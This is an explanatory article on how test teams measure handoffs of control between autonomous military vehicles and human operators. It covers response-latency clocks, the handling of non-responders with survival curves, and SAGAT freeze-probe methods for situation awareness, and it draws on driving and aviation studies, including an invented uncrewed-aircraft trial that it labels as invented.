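# Measuring the quality of control handoffs in human-in-the-loop trials of military autonomy

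## What happens in a scripted transfer of control

A handoff, or transfer of control, passes authority over a vehicle, weapon or task between an autonomous system and a person. In a takeover, the person receives control from the system, as when a pilot takes the stick back from flight software or a soldier steers a ground robot out of a ditch because the robot's planner cannot. In a handoff in the other direction, the person gives control to the system and usually keeps monitoring it.

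Armed forces study these moments in human-in-the-loop trials, which are tests in a simulator or a real vehicle with real operators working the system. Transfers that matter come seldom and at awkward times, so the test team brings them about. It triggers each one at a planned moment, under planned conditions, and records what follows; this is a scripted transfer. (Defence writers also use "human in the loop" for a system that leaves each decision to a person, and "human on the loop" for one that acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. A human-in-the-loop trial can cover both.)

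A transfer can fail even when the autonomy and the operator have each passed their own tests. The autonomy's tests show that it flies well and detects when conditions exceed its limits. The operator's tests show that the operator can fly the aircraft, but in those tests the operator has been flying all along and already knows the speed, the wind and what lies ahead. At a takeover, the operator starts without that knowledge, often in the middle of another job, and receives an aircraft in a state the autonomy could not manage.

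The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Autonomous Systems Guidebook* (2025) describes a team preparing to flight-test an uncrewed aircraft controlled by a neural network. After completing the mandatory airworthiness and safety processes, the team applied System-Theoretic Process Analysis, in which analysts map who commands what and ask how each command could cause harm if it is absent, present, too early, too late, out of order, or lasts too long or too short a time. The team found 50 safety-critical issues that those processes had missed, and made 49 changes to the flight-test procedures. The issues included ambiguous procedures for handoffs between human and autonomy, and a "safety transition" manoeuvre from autonomy to human that might itself be unsafe. It is unclear how many of the 50 issues concerned transfers, and the method does not produce probabilities.

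Wojton, Vickers and colleagues (2021) turned the same worry into a framework in *Characterizing Human-Machine Teaming Metrics for Test and Evaluation*. They work at the Institute for Defense Analyses (IDA), a non-profit that advises the Pentagon, and argue that testers must measure the team as well as its members. Two of their team measures apply directly to handoffs. "Agency shifting" is how and when roles and control change hands and how the team adapts, and "workload transfer" is the passing of tasks from some members to others. Both can be measured only when the two parties work together. The researchers also claim that nobody can predict a team's performance from what is known about its members. That seems too strong, since an operator who needs 12 seconds to find the stick will do badly with a 10-second limit. The briefing collects concepts from earlier research and has no transfer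 data of its own. But testers do need to measure the team, because good scores for the two parties are necessary for a good handoff but don't guarantee one.

### One takeover, event by event

The example below follows one takeover from an invented trial, and its times are also invented. In the trial, 24 operators each take over an uncrewed aircraft 12 times, for a total of 288 takeovers. Each operator sits at a ground station and sorts camera images while the aircraft flies itself along the edge of closed airspace. Then the aircraft's satellite navigation fails and it starts to drift towards the closed side. The time budget, which is the time between the takeover request and the moment when lack of control causes harm, is 10 seconds. If nobody has turned the aircraft away by then, it enters the closed airspace.

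| Event | Seconds from request | What marks it |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | −0.6 | The navigation signal fails |
| Request | 0 | A tone sounds and a message appears |
| First look | 0.9 | The operator's gaze reaches the flight display |
| Hands on controls | 2.2 | A sensor in the stick registers a grip |
| Switch of authority | 2.9 | The software accepts the operator's command to take over |
| First effective input | 4.8 | A stick movement starts to turn the aircraft away from the line |
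| Stable control | 16 | Heading and altitude settle within set limits |
| Recovered awareness | about 25 | No sensor marks it |

The trigger and the request are separate events because the autonomy takes time to detect that it is in trouble, in this case 0.6 seconds. If it had taken four seconds, the operator's measured response time would be the same, because the clock starts at the request, but the operator would have had less of the 10 seconds left. If the autonomy never detects the trouble, the trigger occurs but no request follows.

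First look and hands on controls can come in either order, as some operators grab the stick before looking at anything. Of the events in the middle of the table, only the switch of authority has an exact time, because software triggers it. Until then the stick does nothing. The operator then has full authority but doesn't use it purposefully for another 1.9 seconds, during which the aircraft keeps drifting.

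The numbers in the example are invented, but a driving study also found a long delay between the switch and stable control. In *Transfer from Highly Automated to Manual Control*, Schwarz, Brown and colleagues put 20 drivers in a large moving-base car simulator at the University of Iowa and found that they took 15 to 25 seconds after the physical takeover to return to normal driving. An uncrewed aircraft handles very differently from a car on a highway, so that figure does not carry over, but timing only up to the switch probably still misses most of the transfer.

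The table lists recovered awareness last because no other position suits it better. Situation awareness means perceiving what matters, understanding it and projecting what comes next, and the operator regains these at different times. The operator perceives the drift almost at once, but may work out only much later that the navigation failed and the aircraft's reported position has been wrong ever since. No instrument records recovered awareness, so the test team has to ask the operator or infer it from behaviour.

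### The other direction, and the gap in between

A handoff to the autonomy looks simpler. The operator decides to give up control and sends the command. The autonomy checks that the aircraft is in a state it can handle, and authority switches. The operator then lets go of the controls and watches long enough to see that the aircraft is doing what they intended.

The danger is a gap between the command and the switch in which neither side has control. Suppose the operator presses the button and releases the stick in one movement, while the autonomy takes a second and a half to run its checks, or rejects the command because the aircraft is banking too steeply. The operator believes that the software is flying, but the software is waiting for conditions that nobody is working to restore, and a small message on the display may be the only sign. In the terms of the hazard analysis above, the operator's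 control stopped too soon. The same gap can open in a takeover if the autonomy disengages on request before the operator has taken control. Designers can close it by making the giving side keep control until the receiving side has confirmed, though this creates a short overlap in which both sides may send inputs. If a trial logs only successful switches, its data will not include the gap or the overlap.

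### Types of transfer

Schwarz and colleagues use a scheme from Lu and others that sorts transfers into four types by who starts them and who ends up in control. A pilot can take control or give it to the autonomy, and the autonomy can give control back or take it, as when software pulls up a fighter whose pilot has passed out.

Two other distinctions are independent of this one. In a planned transfer, both sides know in advance that it is coming, for example at a set point on the route. An unplanned transfer is a response to something that just happened. A transfer is voluntary if skipping it would do no harm, and forced if skipping it would lead to an accident or a lost mission. The forced takeovers in Schwarz and colleagues' study included a planned one, at a highway exit that drivers knew about, and an unplanned one, for a slow vehicle ahead that they did not know about. The takeovers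 in the invented trial are unplanned and forced, and the autonomy starts them.

The test team plans every scripted transfer, so "unplanned" can only mean that the operator doesn't know when the transfer will come. By the twelfth takeover, the operator surely knows to expect one, even without knowing the timing.

### What the test team fixes and what it logs

The trigger, the operator's prior task, the time budget and the state of the vehicle at the moment of transfer must all be set before the first run. The Iowa study shows how much work each takes. Drivers made two half-hour drives with the same five events, among them a work zone, a sharp curve and the highway exit. Requests to take control came 5, 10 or 30 seconds before an event. In one drive the car handled most of the events itself, and in the other it issued a request every time. To keep drivers occupied, the team gave them trivia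 questions on a tablet and promised a bonus for a high score. The team also changed the order and locations of the events so that the second drive would not repeat the first.

The form of the request also needs to be held constant. Schwarz and colleagues cite a US test-track study in which drivers took a little over two seconds on average to respond to a single urgent alert, and 17 seconds to respond to one that built up in four stages, perhaps partly because it came with a countdown. Drivers given the staged alert had in effect been told that they had time, so their slower responses don't mean they were worse drivers.

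The team must also decide what happens when nobody takes over. In the Iowa study, the car would have slowed down and pulled over, but a driver always took over first. The car also requested a takeover every time it needed help, so the study provides no evidence about silent failures, as the paper notes.

The simulator stored the vehicle's state and the driver's inputs 240 times a second, and an eye tracker stored gaze 60 times a second. From these data the team computed the response time for each event and then, in five-second slices for up to a minute, speed, lane keeping, steering corrections and the share of time the driver looked at the road. A military trial would add at least the autonomy's state and the time of every change of authority, all on one common clock, because nobody can reconstruct a gap afterwards without them.

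### A real case: the VENOM F-16s

In July 2026 an AI agent flew a modified F-16 at Eglin Air Force Base in Florida. The aircraft belongs to VENOM (Viper Experimentation and Next-generation Operations Model), a joint programme of the US Air Force and the Pentagon's research agency DARPA that turns ordinary fighters into test aircraft for autonomy. DARPA (2026) describes a kit that connects to the flight controls and mission systems, leaves the jet's core software unchanged, and lets the pilot change between human and AI control by flipping a switch. *AI Agent Flies Modified F-16 in DARPA, Air Force VENOM Test* (Smith, 2026) reports that a test pilot stays in the cockpit throughout, and that airworthiness flights began in June after ground testing and simulation dating back to 2024.

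The switch makes the change of authority about as clear-cut as possible and works in both directions, but it covers only one row of the table. DARPA's announcement included no transfer times or measures of how pilots flew after taking control, so the flights are evidence that the mechanism exists, but not that transfers go well. The pilots also have advantages that many future operators will lack. They sit in the aircraft, feel it move, can look outside, and have the job of watching the agent, whereas the operator in the invented trial has a screen and many images to sort.

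In newer arrangements, the person controls the aircraft less directly. Stassis (2026), in *US Air Force F-22 pilot controls unmanned FQ-44 in flight*, reports that an F-22 pilot directed an uncrewed YFQ-44A from the air in October 2026 using high-level directives. A takeover there might mean replacing the aircraft's plan rather than taking the stick, so "first effective input" would need a different definition.

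### Do the US rules set a number?

The Department of Defense's manual for operational tests of autonomous systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), in force since December 2024, sets no maximum takeover time, minimum awareness score or tolerable failure rate. Such limits would be expected in a manual because, according to CSIAC (2025), a Defense Department information centre, instructions and manuals set out what programmes must do, while guidebooks explain how. The manual does require testers to evaluate, among other things, whether users can predict what the system will do when it leaves its expected performance envelope, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour and react in time to prevent harm to the mission. It also lists response time as a measure, but this is the time the system takes to respond to the user. The manual excludes reinforcement learning, in which software learns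 by trial and reward, until test procedures for it mature, so it would not cover a combat agent trained that way.

The 2025 guidebook, which is explicitly not a directive, deals more closely with handoffs. In its pages on human-autonomy teams, the Department of Defense recommends "clear, testable requirements" for handoff protocols and suggests response time and accuracy as useful metrics, but again gives no figures. Elsewhere in the guidebook, it warns that reaction time and accuracy may not capture human performance in a complex setting.

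The Pentagon's policy on autonomy in weapon systems, which these documents fall under, may already have changed. A presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave the Pentagon 90 days to update it, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*.

A single number for all systems would make little sense, since 10 seconds is generous for a slow ground robot and useless for a missile defence battery. But without one, each programme picks its own measure and threshold, and may be tempted to pick a measure on which it does well.

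### Four ways to score the same takeover

Response time suits interface designers and the road-vehicle researchers who produced much of the method, because they have to decide how early a warning must come. They would score the takeover in the table at 2.9 seconds, or 4.8 if they wait for an effective input. Human-factors psychologists, many of them with a background in aviation, tend to favour situation awareness, which they often measure by freezing the simulation and questioning the operator (a technique called SAGAT). A freeze at six seconds might show that the operator is turning the right way without knowing what failed. Test pilots and flight-control engineers look at the control inputs that follow, and would want to know why the aircraft took more than 11 seconds to settle after the first effective input. Safety engineers, and the officials who must accept or reject the system, count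 errors and failed transfers. Of the 288 attempts, they would count this one as a success because the aircraft never crossed the line.

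## Scoring by response time

Response latency is the time from the takeover request to a defined action by the operator. It is useful mainly because it can be compared directly with the time budget. In the hypothetical takeover described earlier, the first effective input came 4.8 seconds into a 10-second budget, leaving 5.2 seconds. An operator who responds after the budget has run out has failed, however well they understand the situation or fly afterwards. Engineers can also use response latency to decide how early the autonomous system must request a takeover.

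Response time is easy to measure and hard to dispute. Software logs both the request and the response, so two teams that apply the same rules to the same log get the same number. Every takeover with a response yields a value, whereas a whole day of testing may produce no failures to count. Teams can also measure response time in live vehicles. They can log when an F-16 pilot flips the switch, even though they can't freeze the aircraft in flight to question the pilot. NASA's *Flight Test Series 6 Results* (2020), a briefing on flights with an uncrewed TigerShark aircraft, lists response time among its analyses.

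### Where the clock starts and stops

A latency means little until the team names the two events that bound it. The table applies six clocks to the invented takeover.

| Clock | Start | Stop | Score (seconds) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gaze latency | Request | Gaze reaches the flight display | 0.9 |
| Hands-on latency | Request | Sensor registers a grip on the stick | 2.2 |
| Switch latency | Request | Software accepts the command to take over | 2.9 |
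| Effective-input latency | Request | Stick movement starts to turn the aircraft away | 4.8 |
| Trigger-to-input time | Navigation fails | Stick movement starts to turn the aircraft away | 5.4 |
| Stabilisation time | Request | Heading and altitude settle | 16 |

If one contractor reported hands-on latency and another reported effective-input latency, their reported response times would differ by 2.6 seconds even if the operators had behaved identically.

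The start event causes less trouble than the stop event. ISO's technical report *Road vehicles* (2020) starts the driver's transition at the time stamp of the request. If an outside fault such as a flat tyre prevents a request, the transition may start instead at the first sign of the fault that the driver can perceive. Problems arise when the operator gets two cues at different times. In one driving experiment, the obstacle was visible three seconds before the request, so drivers could respond before the clock had started. An operator in the invented trial could likewise spot the drift before the tone sounds. Evaluators can identify such cases if they log the trigger as well as the request.

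For a handoff to the autonomy, ISO defines "time to release controls" as the time from the activation of the automation to the driver's full release of the controls. It can measure the gap in which neither side has control. If the operator lets go 1.5 seconds before the software activates, the release time is minus 1.5 seconds. If the software rejects the command, no release time can be measured because the automation never activates.

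### What counts as an effective input

A touch on the stick or a press of a button shows that the operator has noticed the request, but it doesn't change where the aircraft is going. An operator can press a button automatically before finding out what is wrong.

*Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions* (Liang, Calvert and van Lint, 2026), a systematic review of 100 articles, found that driving researchers interpret "the start of manual driving" in two ways. Some stop timing when the driver physically re-engages, for example by putting their hands on the wheel. Others wait for the first meaningful steering or braking input. The review adopted the second interpretation, partly because earlier studies had found that the time drivers take to get their hands and feet ready changes little between takeover scenarios. Military testers have good reason to do the same, because a measure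 that stays the same when a task gets harder can't show that the task has become too hard.

The British standards body BSI (2023) defines takeover time as ending at a "significant intentional intervention by the human driver". This suggests a deliberate steering movement, but a note to the definition also allows use of the switches that turn the automation off. In the two simulator studies in *Your Interface, Your Control* (Gomaa, Engel and colleagues, 2025), pressing a thumb button on the steering wheel stopped the timer.

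Researchers who time the response up to the first control input need a threshold for what counts as an input. Driving studies usually use a steering-wheel angle of 2 degrees or a brake-pedal position of 10%. *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) reports that Gold and others used this threshold in 2013 and many later studies kept it. Another group used a steering acceleration above 5 degrees per second squared, and some papers give no number.

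None of these figures applies to a stick at a ground station, so a military team has to set its own threshold. It could ask operators to rest a hand on the stick in steady flight, record how much the stick moves, and set the threshold just above that. Only inputs after the switch of authority should count, because the grip at 2.2 seconds may jolt the stick past the threshold while the software is still ignoring the stick's input. The input must also go the right way, since a firm push towards the closed airspace would also exceed the threshold. A minimum duration, perhaps a fifth of a second, excludes twitches. The team should fix these rules before the first run, then rerun the analysis with half and double the threshold. If either change reverses the ranking of two designs, the team shouldn't rely on that ranking.

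### Why the slow responses matter most

Response times have a hard lower limit but no natural upper limit, so their distribution has a long tail on the slow side, which pulls the mean above the median. Zhang and colleagues used 14 studies that reported both to derive a factor of 1.123 for converting medians to means.

A rough calculation shows why that ratio matters. Zhang and colleagues put the average takeover time across the driving literature at 2.72 seconds. If individual times follow a log-normal curve, a common choice for skewed data, with this mean and this ratio, the median is 2.4 seconds, the 95th percentile 5.3 and the 99th percentile 7.4. About 1 takeover in 70 would then exceed the seven-second time budget used in many driving studies, even though the mean is more than four seconds below it. Real data may have a fatter or thinner tail than this curve, so a trial should report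 the tail it measured.

The 95th percentile is the time by which 95% of takeovers have had a response. It is a compromise between capturing the slow responses that matter and having enough data to estimate them. In the invented trial of 288 takeovers, about 14 lie beyond the 95th percentile and only about 3 beyond the 99th. Each of the 24 operators takes over 12 times, so those 14 may come from just two or three slow people. The team should therefore show results for each operator and calculate uncertainty by resampling whole operators rather than single takeovers.

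The mean response time still gives some information about the tail. Across 397 experimental conditions, Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and the standard deviation, so response times also tend to vary more in conditions with slower averages. But they warn that accidents may come from extreme cases far outside ordinary data, such as a driver who is asleep.

A plot of the individual times can show more than either figure. Schwarz and colleagues used a three-stage request before the highway exit, with ten seconds per stage. The responses fell into three clusters, with almost none near the average. One group responded after about 7.6 seconds, a larger one after about 22.4, and one driver after 31.6.

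### Operators who never respond

Some operators don't respond before the run ends. The team knows only that they would have taken longer than the run allowed. Statisticians call such an observation censored. It has no exact response time to enter in a spreadsheet, so analysts are often tempted to leave it out.

Suppose the team compares two takeover displays, with ten takeovers each and a time budget of 10 seconds. These are the effective-input latencies, sorted from fastest to slowest:

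- Display A: 3.9, 4.2, 4.4, 4.7, 4.8, 5.0, 5.3, 5.6, 6.2 and 6.9 seconds.
- Display B: 3.1, 3.4, 3.6, 3.8, 4.0, 4.3, 4.7 and 5.1 seconds, and two operators who never responded.

Display B appears faster than Display A only if its two non-responders are dropped, which gives it a mean of 4.0 seconds against 5.1. Those two operators' aircraft, out of ten, flew into closed airspace. If both operators had responded at exactly the tenth second, Display B's mean would be 5.2 seconds, which is worse than Display A's. Its true mean is unknown but can only be higher than 5.2.

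A survival curve keeps everyone in. It plots the share of takeovers still without a response at each moment:

| Seconds after request | Display A, still waiting | Display B, still waiting |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | 90% | 50% |
| 5 | 40% | 30% |
| 6 | 20% | 20% |
| 7 | 0% | 20% |
| 10 | 0% | 20% |

Display B really is faster for most people, and its median of 4.15 seconds beats the 4.9 of Display A. Its curve then goes flat at 20% and stays there. The 95th percentile for Display B is "more than 10 seconds", which is the honest entry for a results table. (Ten takeovers per display are too few to settle the matter. If the displays were equally good, two non-responders among the 20 takeovers would both fall on Display B about a quarter of the time.)

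When runs end at different times, the standard tool is the Kaplan-Meier estimate:

$$S(t)=\prod_{t_i\le t}\left(1-\frac{d_i}{n_i}\right)$$

Here S(t) is the estimated share of operators still waiting at time t, dᵢ is the number of responses at time tᵢ, and nᵢ is the number of operators still waiting and under observation just before tᵢ. Suppose a simulator fault at 3.5 seconds ends the run of one of the two non-responders on Display B. That operator counts toward nᵢ until the fault but not afterward. Two operators have already responded, so the estimated share still waiting is 80%, but only seven of those waiting are still under observation. The next response, at 3.6 seconds, lowers the share by a seventh, to about 69%.

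The method assumes that interrupted operators would have responded as quickly as the rest. This is probably true when a simulator fault ends the run, but it is false when a safety pilot takes the aircraft because the operator looks lost, since those runs were already going badly. In live trials, the team should also calculate a worst case that counts every operator interrupted this way as never responding.

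Published mean response times often don't account properly for missing or very late responses. Zhang and colleagues note that reported averages left out drivers who never reacted, which makes those averages too low. In one of their two studies, Gomaa and colleagues logged the reaction time of a driver who never took over as −2. This works as a code, but if someone later averages the column without knowing about it, ignoring a request will improve the score. When Schwarz and colleagues measured how fast drivers gave control back to the car, they removed times above 20 seconds as outliers and got a mean of 5.31 seconds. That omission does less harm than it would in a takeover, because a driver who keeps the wheel for longer may simply prefer to drive.

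### What driving studies have measured

Most data on response times come from road driving. Zhang and colleagues collected 520 average takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants, ranging from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds. Participants in one study had to brake for a bright red stop sign and took 0.87 seconds, while those in another had a 60-second countdown and took 19.8 seconds. Nearly all the studies used simulator data on steering or braking, but some measured the time to a button press.

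The largest effects came from comparisons within studies. Drivers with a long time budget took 1.35 seconds longer on average than drivers with a short one, and holding a device added 1.33 seconds. Watching or reading something without holding it added only 0.29 seconds. Drivers took about 1.4 seconds longer to respond to a purely visual request than to a sound or a vibration, though that result comes from five or fewer studies. They also responded about a second faster at their second takeover than at their first, so averaging over repeated takeovers makes a design look better than it would on first use.

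The effect of the time budget on latency complicates every comparison. Zhang and colleagues explain this effect by distinguishing the ability to respond quickly from the motivation to do so. A driver with time to spare checks the mirrors and adjusts the seat. Latency under a generous budget therefore reflects when people chose to act, and a slower response may be a sign of care. Latency can be used to compare two designs only if operators had the same time budget and instructions, and it does not measure the quality of the response.

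To estimate how much time a system should give drivers to take over, Liang and colleagues subtracted the takeover times from the time budgets that ten studies had recommended. On average, drivers took 2.65 seconds and had 6.00 seconds left over. The reviewers suggest that the best buffer may be two to three times the takeover time, but the evidence for that is thin. Of the nine studies in their table that tried more than one budget, six recommended the longest they had tried, so the size of the buffer partly depends on which budgets the experimenters chose to test. The studies also judged the budgets by different criteria, from collision rates to the preferences of older drivers.

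Liang and colleagues would replace fixed time budgets with adaptive ones, in which the system predicts how long each driver will need and adds a buffer. They expect outcomes to improve as the budget grows and then decline gently, partly because drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm. They present this curve as qualitative and still in need of testing. If the system predicted only the average response time, the slowest responses would also exceed the budget unless the buffer was long enough.

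Nearly all these figures come from simulators. The reviewers contrast them with 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers, which averaged 1.14 seconds. The people in those cars were probably test drivers whose job was to watch the road, so the use of simulators may not be the only reason for the difference.

### Uncrewed aircraft and the "measured response"

For aircraft, the closest body of work concerns air traffic control. Researchers at NASA and California State University Long Beach wanted to know whether remote pilots answer controllers quickly enough to share airspace with crewed aircraft. They call the full delay the "measured response". Vu, Morales and colleagues, in *Influence of UAS Pilot Communication and Execution Delay on Controller's Acceptability Ratings*, divide it into four parts:

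1. The pilot's verbal delay, from the end of the controller's instruction to the start of the pilot's reply.
2. The pilot's execution delay, from the end of the instruction to the moment the pilot starts to carry it out.
3. The aircraft's delay in responding to the pilot's command.
4. The delay before the manoeuvre shows on the controller's screen.

The first two overlap, since both start when the instruction ends. The table sets the team's results beside two earlier studies that they cite.

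| Setting | Mean verbal delay (seconds) | Execution delay (seconds) |
|---|---|---|
| Crewed aircraft, exchanges in three en route sectors | 2.7 to 3.3 | Not reported |
| Remote pilots in a simulator with no other tasks | 2.5 | 1.7 to 7.63 |
| Remote pilot, 1.5 seconds added to each delay | 2.07 | 6.27 (mean) |
| Remote pilot, 5 seconds added to each delay | 5.43 | 9.98 (mean) |

In the experiment with added delays, eight experienced controllers handled simulated traffic that included one uncrewed aircraft, and the analysis used seven of them. They rated the pilot's verbal delay acceptable 92% of the time when it was short and 64% when it was long. With so few people, the difference in average ratings was not statistically significant. Non-response was also a problem in the crewed-aircraft recordings, where controllers had to repeat 12% of their messages, sometimes because the pilot had not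 answered, and the standard deviations were larger than the means.

These pilots were already in control of their aircraft, so none of the figures is a takeover time. A takeover needs no spoken reply, but the operator has to find out what the aircraft is doing, so the figures could be higher or lower than takeover times. Response times also depend on the pilots' instructions. In *Measured Response to UAS Pilot Commands*, a related study by Ziccardi, eight pilots had orders to respond as quickly as possible, so their times reflect ability more than everyday behaviour.

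Published data on how long pilots take to revert to manual control of military uncrewed aircraft are hard to find. Fern, Rorie and colleagues studied a related problem, the displays that help remote pilots avoid other traffic, in *An Evaluation of Detect and Avoid (DAA) Displays for Unmanned Aircraft Systems*, a joint effort of NASA and the Air Force Research Laboratory.

The four-part breakdown is still useful for military trials, because the operator is only one source of delay. A link through a geostationary satellite adds roughly 0.7 seconds each way. Over such a link, an effective input made 4.8 seconds after the tone at the ground station would reach the aircraft 6.2 seconds after the aircraft sent the request. That would leave 3.8 seconds of the budget, rather than the 5.2 seconds calculated from a clock at the ground station.

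### Which driving findings carry over

Response times in military trials should have a long tail of slow responses, as drivers' takeover times do and, judging by the large standard deviations, pilots' replies to controllers do. Military operators will probably also respond more slowly when they have more time. Full hands should delay a soldier who holds a tablet while a ground robot drives itself, since the soldier has to put down one thing before picking up another. At a ground station, where a new message competes with several screens for attention, requests that use sound or vibration should get faster responses than purely visual ones, though a noisy vehicle or a headset full of radio traffic could weaken the advantage of sound.

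The times from driving studies, including the seven-second budget and the six-second buffer, do not carry over to military operators. A driver sits in the vehicle that needs help and can see the road by looking up. A military operator may supervise several vehicles and must first work out which one needs help, which lengthens the response. But armed forces can also shorten response times by selecting operators and drilling them in takeovers, while most driving studies recruit ordinary drivers. The driving data do not show which effect is larger, so a military team has to measure its own operators on its own link, during the work they would be doing when a request arrives.

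## Scoring by situation awareness

Response latency measures when an operator acts, but not whether the operator understands the situation. In the hypothetical takeover, the aircraft could turn only left or right. An operator who grabbed the stick and guessed would turn away from the closed airspace about half the time, and the log would record a good response. The same operator might then steer by the map, which has been wrong since the navigation failure.

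Mica Endsley, an engineer who later became chief scientist of the US Air Force, argues that testers should measure directly what the operator knows. She developed the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) in the 1980s and describes it in a chapter of Garland and Endsley's *Experimental Analysis and Measurement of Situation Awareness* (1995). The test team freezes a simulation, blanks the displays, asks the operator about the situation and compares the answers with what was actually happening. Endsley objects to inferring awareness from behaviour because behaviour depends on many other things. For example, an operator who misunderstands the situation may succeed by luck, or one who understands it well may fail because of a slow satellite link.

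She also objects to asking operators to rate their own awareness, because they don't know what they have missed. Bell and Waag's ratings of 238 F-15 pilots, in the same volume, give this some support. Supervisors and fellow pilots largely agreed about who had good awareness, with correlations of about 0.9. The pilots' ratings of themselves correlated with those judgements at only 0.45 to 0.57. The gap is wide, although talk within squadrons about who had good awareness may have inflated the first figure.

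Measuring knowledge separately also avoids a circular argument that Charles Billings warns against in the volume's opening commentary. If the only evidence that an operator lost awareness is that the aircraft crossed the line, then "lost awareness" can't explain the crossing. Billings also calls situation awareness an abstraction that nobody can measure, but he accepts that researchers can measure what an operator knows about the relevant parts of a situation, which is all SAGAT requires.

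### From goals to questions

Before writing any questions, the team has to work out what the operator needs to know, usually through goal-directed task analysis. Analysts interview experienced operators and break the job down into goals, the decisions each goal requires, and the information each decision requires. They start from goals because a list based on the existing displays would leave out anything the displays don't show.

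For the invented trial, one branch of the analysis might look like this:

- **Goal:** keep the aircraft out of closed airspace.
- **Decision:** which way to turn after a takeover, and how sharply.
- **Level 1 information (perception):** heading, bank angle, airspeed and wind.
- **Level 2 information (comprehension):** which readings the operator can still trust.
- **Level 3 information (projection):** where the aircraft will be in ten seconds.

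Each item then becomes one or more queries. Here is one for each level.

| Level | Query | What counts as correct | Where the truth comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | What is the aircraft's heading? | Within 10 degrees of the actual heading | Simulator log |
| 2 | Which reading, if any, can you no longer trust: heading, airspeed, map position or none? | Map position | Test script |
| 3 | If the controls stay as they are, when will the aircraft enter the closed airspace: within 5 seconds, in 5 to 15 seconds, later or never? | The option that contains the true time | Simulation run forward from the freeze |

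The 10 degrees in the first row is a tolerance band. Endsley recommends scoring each answer as right if it falls inside such a band and wrong otherwise, and gives the example of accepting a groundspeed within 10 miles per hour of the actual one. A sensible width is the largest error that wouldn't change what the operator ought to do. The team should set the width before the first run, as with the thresholds for control inputs.

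When the simulator's computer can't supply the correct answer to a query, Endsley has an experienced observer with access to all the information judge it. In the invented trial, an operator who reads the map correctly after the failure will still give the wrong position, because the map is wrong. Billings borrows a distinction from Richard Pew between ideal awareness, which matches reality perfectly, attainable awareness, which is the best anyone could achieve with the information available, and actual awareness. When operators fall short of what is attainable, the cause is their training or the way the displays present the information. When even attainable awareness falls far short of the ideal, the designers have left something out. The team should therefore record, for every query, whether the displays gave the operator any way of knowing the answer.

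### Running a freeze

Endsley's procedure has six steps:

1. Explain every query to the operators and let them practise. Three to five practice freezes are usually enough.
2. Tell them to do their job as they normally would and to treat the queries as secondary.
3. Stop the simulation at a moment they can't predict, and blank every display. If several operators share the simulation, question them all at once and don't let them talk.
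4. Ask a random selection of the queries. Encourage guesses, but let operators skip a query if they have no idea.
5. End the freeze after a fixed time, however many queries remain. Endsley found no trouble with freezes of two minutes, and no sign that memories had faded after five.
6. Count skipped queries as wrong, and ignore any that the team didn't ask.

The selection in the fourth step has to be random because people pay attention to what they expect to be tested on. If every freeze included the heading query, answers about heading would improve, perhaps only because operators had stopped watching something else. The team can ask certain queries at every freeze, but should mix them with random ones from the full set. It also shouldn't leave out queries that seem unimportant at that moment. An operator who hasn't noticed the navigation failure will think a question about trusting the map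 is pointless. And if the team asked only about urgent matters, operators could tell from the questions what was urgent.

Endsley doesn't penalise guessing, because operators also rely on experience and default assumptions when they make real decisions.

The basic score is the proportion of correct answers, which the team should report separately for each level. For example, an overall score of 0.65 six seconds after the request could be the average of 0.95 at level 1, 0.35 at level 2 and 0.65 at level 3. Nearly all of these operators would know their heading, but most would wrongly trust the map.

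Endsley recommends choosing freeze times at random so that operators can't predict them. No freeze should come in the first three to five minutes of a run, because operators need time to understand the situation, and no two should come within a minute of each other. Freezes should also not be timed to particular events, because earlier studies had shown that operators notice the pattern and prepare. Some freezes will then come when little is happening, and analysts can separate those out later.

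### From snapshots to a recovery time

A freeze measures awareness at a single moment. To measure how long awareness takes to return after a handoff, a team can freeze different takeovers at different delays and combine the results.

This seems to break Endsley's rule about events, since every such freeze follows a takeover. The solution is to make a takeover a poor predictor of a freeze. In the invented trial, the software could freeze half of the takeovers, each at a delay drawn at random from 0, 2, 4, 6, 8, 10, 15 or 30 seconds after the request, and let the other half run on. It would also add decoy freezes when no takeover is in progress. Decoys during image sorting would also measure how much operators know before a request, and decoys several minutes into manual flight would measure the baseline to which awareness should return.

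Suppose that the average score is 0.40 at the request and 0.80 at baseline. The simplest curve between them closes a fixed share of the remaining gap in each second:

$$A(t)=B-(B-A_0)\,e^{-t/\tau}$$

Here A(t) is the score t seconds after the request, A₀ is the starting score, B is the baseline, and τ is the time constant, the time the score takes to close about 63% of the gap between A₀ and B. The scores below use a time constant of 6 seconds.

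| Seconds after request | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 | 10 | 15 | 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score | 0.40 | 0.51 | 0.59 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.80 |

If the team counts awareness as recovered when it reaches 90% of baseline, or 0.72, the recovery time is

$$t_{90}=\tau\ln\frac{B-A_0}{0.1\,B}=6\ln\frac{0.40}{0.08}\approx 9.7\ \text{seconds}$$

Scoring the handoff by situation awareness leaves 0.3 seconds of the 10-second budget, compared with 5.2 seconds when scoring by the first effective input. That input came at 4.8 seconds, when the average situation awareness score would be only 0.62.

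The recovery time depends heavily on the chosen threshold. The same curve reaches 80% of baseline after 5.5 seconds and 95% after 13.8 seconds. Guessing also makes recovery look faster. If every query offered four options, an operator who knew nothing would score 0.25 on average. Correcting for this raises the time to 90% of baseline from 9.7 to 11.9 seconds.

The shape of the curve is also an assumption. Awareness can't improve until the operator looks at the flight display, so a real curve may stay flat for the first second. As with response times, the average can hide separate groups, such as operators who realise after 3 seconds that the map is wrong and others who take 20.

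### What the curve costs

Each takeover can supply only one point on the curve. SAGAT normally resumes the simulation after the queries, but an operator who has just spent two minutes thinking about which reading not to trust can't go back to an ordinary takeover. Endsley's one-minute rule would prevent a second freeze during the same recovery anyway. The team also loses every measurement after the freeze. For example, a freeze at 4 seconds comes before the 4.8-second input, so that takeover has no effective-input latency.

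If the team freezes 144 of the 288 takeovers, it gets 18 at each of the eight delays. For a single query with a score of about 0.65, 18 answers give a standard error of about 0.11. The curve rises by only 0.03 between 8 and 10 seconds, so the team can't tell from individual points when awareness recovers. It has to fit a curve to all eight points, and its estimate will depend partly on the shape it assumes for the curve.

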